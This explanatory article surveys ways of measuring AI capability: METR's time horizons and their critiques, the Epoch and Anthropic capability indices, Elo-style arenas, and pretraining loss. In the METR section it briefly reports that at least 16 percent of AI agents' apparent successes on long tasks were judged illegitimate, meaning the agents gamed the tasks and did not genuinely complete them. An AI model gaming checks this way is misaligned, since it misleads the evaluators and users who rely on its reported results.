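This is Rasch's model with an added slope, and it uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the results. METR sets each task's difficulty by timing people before any AI system attempts the task, which gives the scale a unit that people understand. The method also assumes that tasks that take people equally long are about equally difficult for AI.

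### The estimates so far

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They used 170 tasks from HCAST, RE-Bench and a new set of very short software tasks, which they needed to measure models from before 2023. The longest horizon of any available model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR released a second version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR (2026) also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Five of them are shown here, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

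| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

When METR added tasks to its suite, GPT-4's estimated time horizon fell by more than half, though the model had not changed. The horizon depends on which tasks the testers include, even though both suites measure it in minutes of human working time. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says this was a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

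The estimates became less certain as the models improved. Aigazine reported METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98. METR then corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally because the suite has few very long tasks. METR reported in May 2026 that the best public models had horizons of about 12 hours at 50 percent success and 1.5 hours at 80 percent, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 50 percent horizon is eight times the 80 percent horizon, or three doublings, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.46. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers had judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate. METR also warned that month that measurements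 above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite was running short of hard tasks.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Whether that pace means that ability is accelerating is disputed.

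### Whether long tasks are hard tasks

A task can take people a long time without being difficult. Copying out a telephone directory by hand would take weeks, but a computer can do it immediately. METR tries to exclude such tasks by using only coherent pieces of work that nobody could easily split up. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A proper long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

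Whether human time predicts difficulty for AI is an empirical question. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined it using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for the AI systems and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time, whereas METR's method assumes a straight line. Over the whole suite, human time predicted difficulty well, and the relation was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. For an AI system, a 25-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

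Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's method did. It mainly changes the estimates for models from the GPT-4 period, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and hardly affects those for the strongest models. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks much longer than a day. If the curve flattened there, horizons would rise sharply with little improvement in ability, and if it steepened, they would rise little even with a large improvement.

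Their model gives each AI system an ability in the Rasch sense, with no reference to minutes. When they rescaled these abilities, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from their own improved method were. METR's chart may therefore be a good chart of ability with an axis that is wrongly labelled in human time, at least between 2 and 30 minutes.

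Researchers also disagree about why success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an AI agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work a task contains. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of 4 hours would complete 50 percent of 4-hour tasks, 25 percent of 8-hour tasks and 6 percent of 16-hour tasks. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than this on long tasks, and Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

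*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that neither conclusion follows from such data, because the same curve can arise from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest, and its risk of failure is constant within each task. Across all tasks, it survives the first hour 73 percent of the time, and if it does, it survives the second 80 percent of the time. The second figure is higher because most of the early failures were on the tasks with the one-hour half-life, not because the agent becomes more reliable during a task.

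Repeated attempts at the same task suggest that such differences are large. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of all sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same result. The standard curve would predict about 60 percent if attempts were independent. The 50 percent in a two-hour horizon is therefore an average across tasks, many of which the system consistently completes or consistently fails, so an employer who knows only how long a job takes still doesn't know whether the system can do it.

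### Whose working time

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's contractors are new to each task, whereas an employee knows the project, the code and the people who wrote it. METR says its figures therefore probably overestimate how long an expert would take, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. If a long-standing employee could do the same work in 30 minutes, a system with a two-hour horizon would replace only half an hour of that employee's time.

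METR leaves out failed attempts when it computes a task's length. If two people finish in three hours and a third gives up after six, the third attempt is evidence that the task can take some people more than six hours, and dropping it makes the task look shorter than it is. But people can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the task, and then their hours aren't evidence of its length.

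In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much these choices matter. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Differences between people could have a larger effect. If METR's timings were all off by the typical spread between people, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28.

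The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, as we should expect if the errors affect all tasks alike. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, then every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. Only errors that vary with task length would change the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. Long tasks would then look too short relative to the others, and METR would be underestimating the growth.

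Random errors in the timings also bias the horizon. They blur the relation between time and success, so the fitted curve is too flat. For a model that can already do most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too high. In a check of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggests that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent. A small group of tasks can affect the horizon just as much. About 15 percent of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon would be 40 percent shorter, mostly because this would remove its high scores on RE-Bench, which METR considers legitimate.

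METR had no usable human timings for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, people had completed timed attempts for only 5, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR tested whether the results hold in other fields by applying the method to existing benchmarks, using published results instead of new experiments. The researchers had to adjust the formula, for instance to allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and they warn of large errors where the published results lack detail. They found similar exponential growth in other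 fields but very different horizons. METR expects a single system's horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

A system that can do two-hour programming tasks, then, may not be able to do two-hour tasks of other kinds. In some fields the idea of a horizon hardly applies. When METR tried tasks that require understanding video, it found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues (2026) with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. We can still compute a 50 percent horizon in such cases, but it is a poor predictor of which tasks the system can do.

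In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents operate a computer as an office worker would, human working time only partly predicts difficulty. Of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, 76 percent were hard for the agents, compared with 57 percent of those that take between 30 minutes and two hours and 44 percent of those that take less than 30 minutes. The agents used more steps on longer tasks, but a short task could defeat them because it required them to perceive something on the screen or respond to it. People do this so easily that it adds almost nothing to their working time. Working time is therefore likely to understate this kind of difficulty in any field where people have skills that machines lack.

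Work that requires judgment is another weak area. In one task from METR's November update, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither result fits easily on a scale of human working time, because the scale needs a clear line between success and failure, which judgment-heavy work often lacks.

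These limits matter because, as Nathan Witkin writes in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. It says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, because its tasks require little context, come from a few fields, and are much "cleaner" than real work, with instructions that leave little out and results that a program can check. Its researchers found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. METR and its critics therefore disagree less than it seems. Both accept that the horizon measures performance on self-contained technical tasks, and they differ mainly on how well this predicts performance on other work.

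### Tasks that no person has finished

When nobody has finished a task, there is no completion time to measure. If mathematicians have worked on a conjecture for a total of 500 years without success, we know the task takes more than 500 years of that kind of effort, but it could take 501 or 50,000, or perhaps no amount of time would be enough. An expert can still guess how long a person would need, as METR's experts do for many of the long tasks, but no one can check the guess.

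Cotra raises a different problem with very long tasks, which is that they are easier to divide among several people. Someone debugging a single error has to keep the whole situation in mind and couldn't usefully give half of it to a colleague. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and a project that would take one person years is nearly always better divided. Many such projects may really be collections of tasks that last a few weeks each. If so, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some copies planning and others doing the work, and a horizon of ten years would be no harder to reach than one of ten weeks. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead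 of the hours of one person. This would exclude length that comes only from having too few people, but it would be much more expensive to measure because testers would have to hire teams.

*BRIDGE* (2026) avoids the expense by reversing METR's procedure. It estimates the difficulty of tasks from AI models' results, uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into minutes, and then predicts how long people would take on tasks nobody has timed. This could put many more benchmarks on the same axis. But these predictions can't test whether human time tracks difficulty for AI, because the method assumes it does. For a task no person has finished, the predicted time would be an extrapolation, and all the evidence about the task's difficulty would come from comparing AI models with one another.

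## Measuring AI systems against one another

Testers who can't find or afford people to time on a task can still find out which of two AI systems does it better. They don't have to decide which experts to recruit or whether those experts tried hard enough. The comparison can also cost very little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents the method behind the ECI, which uses existing benchmark scores and which a computer can fit in seconds. It required no new tests and, as Ho and colleagues point out, no votes from users.

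Comparisons between AI systems also keep working after the systems have surpassed every human. Chess programs have improved enormously since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a match between this year's program and last year's still shows that improvement. Language models have reached the same point on some research tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make the code for training a language model run faster, and Anthropic treats a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to four to eight hours of a person's work. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved a 17-fold speed-up, Opus 4.6 a 34-fold speed-up, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, a 52-fold speed-up. All three models passed the human threshold, but their speed-ups still distinguish them.

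### How the index joins different tests

A single benchmark distinguishes between models only within a narrow range. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much better than the first. At the other extreme, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho and colleagues wanted one scale long enough for all four models. Their equation is

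expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

This is Rasch's formula with a slope, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models well but soon becomes too easy as models improve.

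Two models that have never taken the same test can be compared if a third model has taken both of their tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50 percent on the easier one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88 percent on it, which puts B 20 points above A. B scores 27 percent on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above B's capability. Model C takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50 percent, so C is 10 points above B and 30 above A.

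Real scores never fit together so neatly, and nobody knows the slopes in advance. The computer therefore searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits all the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores, fewer than one in five of the 6,802 possible for their 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

The calculation doesn't use release dates or the computing power that went into each model, so a fairly steady rise in estimated capabilities from year to year is a finding rather than an assumption built into the method.

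### The two anchors and the leaders

Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to the WinoGrande benchmark, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. This put GPT-4 at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI instead anchored the scale to two models, setting the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sold under the same name, is at 134.3.) One unit on the old scale is therefore about 24 ECI points, and GPT-4's score converts to 125. Its current ECI is 126.2, and the difference of about one point comes from newer data and a revised fitting method.

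Epoch AI says it may revisit these calibration points as new models and benchmarks arrive. Doing so could change every published score even if the models stayed the same. The scores already change slightly whenever Epoch AI adds results, because it estimates everything at once.

Epoch AI fixes the values of the two anchors, so these values have no uncertainty of their own. The scores below come from data Epoch AI collected up to 1 September 2026.

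| Model | ECI | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.5–150.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | 54.3 | 32.6–71.8 |

The intervals are narrow near the anchors and very wide for weak models, for which most benchmarks are much too hard. The first three models have almost the same interval, so these figures don't establish an order among them. The intervals also depend on the fit. In an earlier set of results, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.2. The model's later interval is a little over half as wide.

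Measurement at the top of the scale is also weakened because few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most of the scores therefore lie on the flat part of the curve near zero, where a large difference in capability changes the score very little. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

Newer models have since taken the lead. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November 2026 their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top. A two-point lead is small, worth at most 4 percentage points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and about 10 on one with ARC-AGI's.

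### One number for several skills

The equation gives each model a single capability value, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is an oversimplification. They wanted to see how well the simplest method would work, and it works fairly well. Its predictions account for an average of 81 percent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent on those with more than 25.

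The prediction errors vary by developer. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data by their colleague Greg Burnham, who found that two components explain most of the differences in scores. One is roughly general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

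Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for particular fields. GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 in mathematics, meaning that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. In software engineering, Lee puts it at 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. On these scores, a company choosing between the two should use Fable 5.1 for software engineering and GPT-6 Astra for mathematics, whichever ranks higher on the general index.

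Which model comes first on the general index depends partly on which benchmarks Epoch AI collects. The method uses average scores rather than answers to single questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A highly specialized system may score low on the index even if it is excellent at the task it was built for. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes these models look closer to the leading models than they are.

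### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, sometimes called the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the method, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. More benchmarks should give smaller errors, and outsiders can't train for tests they have never seen, but they can't check the results either. Anthropic at first published the results only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off it. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's use different tests, so their scores can't be compared, even when they are as close as o1's (142.5 and 142.7, respectively).

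Anthropic uses the index to look for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Its safety policy has a capability threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI development, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. Because Anthropic can't easily measure how much of its progress is due to its models, it measures whether capabilities in general are improving faster than before. It reasons that AI can't be accelerating progress if there is no such speedup. If there is one, Anthropic still has to find out why.

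Mythos Preview was the first serious test of this reasoning. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which had risen by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. In a passage of the Mythos report quoted by the forum user andsoitis, Anthropic attributes the improvement to particular advances by human researchers, who had no meaningful help from the models then available. It adds that the size of the upward bend varies a lot with the choice of data and method.

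That explanation may well be right, but the index can't confirm it, because it shows only the bend. The explanation comes from Anthropic's knowledge of its own research. Such a bend is also hard to detect reliably. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on artificial data, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the cases where nothing had accelerated.

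Missing a real acceleration would be worse. According to the summary of Anthropic's method, few of its benchmarks have a difficulty above the capability of its best model. If sufficiently hard benchmarks run out, models may seem to improve at the old rate when they are improving faster, and a steady trend would no longer rule out an acceleration. Anthropic has still kept the method, and its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 has a section on the index's trajectory.

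### What a mismatch can show

Ratings are based on direct competition between systems instead of benchmarks. Elo's formula converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score. The last column of this table shows how many games are needed to learn as much about the gap as one game between equally rated systems would reveal, ignoring draws.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected points in 100 games | Games needed |
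|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 24 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 91% | 9 | 3 |
| 800 | 99% | 1 | 26 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 250 |

If a strong program beats a weak one 100 times in a row, the rating gap between them is probably large, but the games provide almost no information about how large. Such a streak would occur 37 percent of the time if the true gap were 800 points, 90 percent of the time if it were 1,200, and even more often if it were 3,000.

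Players of intermediate strength help in estimating large gaps. If A scores 91 percent against B, and B scores 91 percent against C, each gap is 400 points, and A should be 800 points ahead of C. This assumes that odds multiply, so that 10 to 1 followed by 10 to 1 makes 100 to 1. If C occasionally wins for reasons that have little to do with general strength, such as a trap that A always falls into, the actual odds could be quite different. The international chess federation, FIDE, is cautious about large gaps, and for most players it treats any gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400 when it updates ratings.

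A rating scale that runs from a weak program to a superhuman one therefore depends on many comparisons between programs of similar strength, and on the assumption that these comparisons can be combined into a single scale. The ECI relies on the same assumption but uses benchmarks to connect the systems it rates.

### When the pool changes

A rating also depends on who else is in the pool. Suppose that in every game, one player gains as many points as the other loses. A child enters at 1,200, improves to 1,800 and then quits chess. The 600 points she gained came from her opponents, whose ratings are now lower even though they play as well as before. A player who enters at 1,500, sinks to 1,300 and quits leaves 200 extra points with the other players. The ratings of the remaining players can thus fall or rise over the years even if their strength stays the same.

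FIDE tries to counteract the first effect by using a larger multiplier for young and new players, who can then gain more points than their opponents lose. But the chess statistician Jeff Sonas showed in work for FIDE that players with low ratings still scored better against higher-rated opponents than the formula predicted. On 1 March 2024 FIDE raised the rating of every player below 2,000 by 40 percent of the distance to 2,000. A player at 1,000 went to 1,400, which became the new minimum.

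The adjustment changed the predicted scores considerably, although the players' skill had not changed. Before it, a player rated 1,400 was 600 points behind one rated 2,000 and had an expected score of 3 percent. Afterwards, the gap was 360 points and the expected score was 11 percent. Anyone comparing club players' ratings from 2023 and 2025 has to correct for this, just as they would correct prices for inflation.

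Hobbyists' lists rate the best chess programs above 3,600, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating, in 2014, was 2,882. The difference between these ratings means very little, because the programs on the lists play only each other. Measuring the true gap would take many games between programs and people, and people would lose nearly all of them at this level, which would make the gap hard to estimate precisely.

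Even the rating gaps between chess programs depend on how testers run the games. The strongest programs draw most games from the normal starting position, so testers often begin from positions that favor one side. More games then end in a win, and the rating gaps grow. The current Stockfish is clearly stronger than the version from five years ago, but the size of its rating lead depends partly on which starting positions the testers choose.

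### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Ratings place all players on a single scale, which can't represent cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. If three programs each always play a different move and meet equally often, each wins half its games and they all get the same rating. Elo's formula then predicts a 50 percent chance of winning for every game, although the winner is certain in advance.

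In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues found a cycle in published results for Go programs. One stripped-down version of AlphaGo beat a second about 70 percent of the time, the second almost always beat the commercial program Zen, and Zen beat the first about 60 percent of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these results predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings.

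They proposed giving each player two further numbers, x and y, which describe its style of play. The log-odds that A beats B become

rating of A − rating of B + (x of A × y of B − y of A × x of B).

Exchanging A and B reverses the sign of the whole expression, as it should, since A's odds of winning are B's odds of losing. If there are no cycles, the part in brackets is zero and the formula is Elo's. In rock-paper-scissors the ratings are equal, and the style numbers account for all the results.

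Cycles also make ratings depend on how many players of each kind take part. If a second scissors program joins the three and each program plays every other once, rock wins two games out of three, each scissors program averages half a point a game, and paper wins one game in three. Rock gets the highest rating without having changed, and that rating implies it should beat paper, to which it always loses. To prevent this, Balduzzi and colleagues suggest averaging results so that identical copies share a single player's weight. They show that the same problem can affect averages over benchmarks, because anyone can add more tests of a kind that a favored system does well on.

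### Language-model arenas

The best-known ratings of language models come from a website that researchers at Berkeley started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators fit ratings to all the votes at once, using Elo's formula. For a long time they anchored the scale by giving an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114.

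The votes come from people with real requests, which developers can't know in advance as they can the questions in a published benchmark. But visitors vote for the answer they prefer, and they may not notice when it is wrong. They also like long answers with headings and lists. In August 2024 the operators began estimating the effect of length and formatting on the votes and subtracting it from the ratings. GPT-4o mini then fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

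Cycles can arise here even if every visitor's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of visitors rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes, so all three models get the same rating. If more programmers join the site and most of them belong to the first group, A will get the highest rating.

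Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed criticism of the arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Some of them worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete in the arena. They found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 percent. Developers can use such data to train models that visitors will like.

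Choosing the best of many versions raises a score even when the versions are equally good. If the ratings of 27 equally good versions each have a random error of about 10 points, the highest-rated version will appear about 20 points better than it is. To gauge such errors, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names, and the copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069.

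LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that testing helps developers find out what people want. It also rejected the assumption that the versions are equally good. It argued that some basketball players really are better shooters than others, so the highest average in a league isn't merely the result of picking the top number from many. Both sides have a point, since a version can score highest because it is better or because it is lucky. The more the versions differ in quality, the more likely the top scorer is to be a better model rather than a lucky one. A lucky version's advantage shrinks as new votes come in after its release.

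It is harder to answer the objection that the version a developer chooses to have rated may not be the one the public gets. In April 2025 Meta advertised an LMArena rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the rated version was a customized one, and it changed its rules.

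Other testers have applied ratings to longer pieces of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a rating of 1,853 on its version of GDPval's tasks, 130 points above Fable 5. A gap of that size corresponds to Fable 5.1 winning about 68 percent of comparisons between the two. On a second set of office tasks, Fable 5.1 has 1,694 points and Claude Opus 5 has 1,685, which is effectively a tie, with Fable 5.1 expected to win 51 percent of comparisons.

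### What a lead is worth

The gap between two systems' ratings predicts how often judges will prefer one system's output to the other's. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports ratings for building interactive three-dimensional scenes, with Fable 5.2 at 1,271 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1,204. The 67-point gap means that judges should prefer Fable's scene about 60 percent of the time. Both ratings are uncertain by 25 to 28 points in either direction. If these errors are independent, the true figure is probably between 54 and 65 percent. A studio could use this prediction to choose between the two models. But two poor models could have the same 67-point gap as two excellent ones, so the studio would still have to look at the scenes to find out whether either model's work was good enough to sell.

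Epoch AI's own index, the ECI, has this limit. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the ECI, but when staff graded their work by hand, Fable averaged 82 percent of the standard and Astra 65 percent. A manager who relied on the index would have expected them to perform about equally and could not have known that both would fall short.

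Ho and colleagues tried to give their capability scores a practical meaning by converting them into time horizons. They fitted the conversion on about 60 percent of the models for which METR had published horizons and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-5's score of 2.65 converts to about three hours, which is between METR's two estimates of 138 and 214 minutes. The conversion is possible because METR had already paid people to do the tasks, so the scores get their practical meaning from the human measurements that the index was supposed to avoid. The conversion also depends on the quality of METR's tasks, and no data support it beyond the longest of them.

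Ho and colleagues suggest comparing new models with familiar ones instead. GPT-5 scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, and many people have used both models and have some sense of the difference. Two more gains of that size would lead to a model at about 198. Ho and colleagues ask which tasks such a model could do, but they have no answer.

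## Measuring how well a model predicts text

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Pretraining loss measures how well it does this. Testers can calculate the loss using only text the model hasn't seen and the probability the model gave to each token, so they don't need experts, rival models or tasks.

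Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for the other tokens. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is about 1.54. A better model that gives "chocolate" 0.4 and the other two words the same probabilities has a loss of about 1.07.

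Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. The first model's perplexity is 4.6, which means its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. The second model's perplexity is 2.9.

### Why predicting is the same as compressing

A good predictor makes it possible to store text in less space. The method divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible next token, each as wide as that token's probability. "Really" gets a slice 0.2 wide, which is then divided in the same way for the following token. "Like" gets half of that slice, or 0.1, and "chocolate" gets a tenth of that, or 0.01. A receiver with the same model can redraw the slices and recover the words from any number inside the last one. Identifying a slice 0.01 wide takes about log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, while the better model's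 last slice is 0.04 wide and takes about 4.6 bits, plus a bit or two for rounding in each case.

The conversion also works in reverse. A compressor that stores one continuation in 3 bits and another in 5 amounts to a predictor that gives them probabilities of 1/8 and 1/32.

A model can compress text better if it has skills such as arithmetic as well as a good memory for phrases. If a text contains the sum 317 + 486 = 803, a model that can add needs almost no bits to store the answer, while one that can't add needs about ten, because there are a thousand possibilities for the three digits.

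### OpenAI's case for a shared measure

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of modern AI's techniques for particular skills harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He therefore thinks that anyone who wants to understand the pace of AI should track how fast the compressors improve. He published OpenAI's own measurements to start this tracking, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

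The values in the first column of figures are OpenAI's, and the other columns convert them.

| Point on OpenAI's curve | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| Models that began to produce major mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.98–1.01 |

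All the measurements use the same text, taken from OpenAI's internal code. Using internal code matters because a model that saw the test text during training can get a low loss by remembering it. In remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's researchers call the company's codebase their best held-out text because they know it isn't public. They joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

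Log-perplexity has recently started falling much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and five to six months at the new one.

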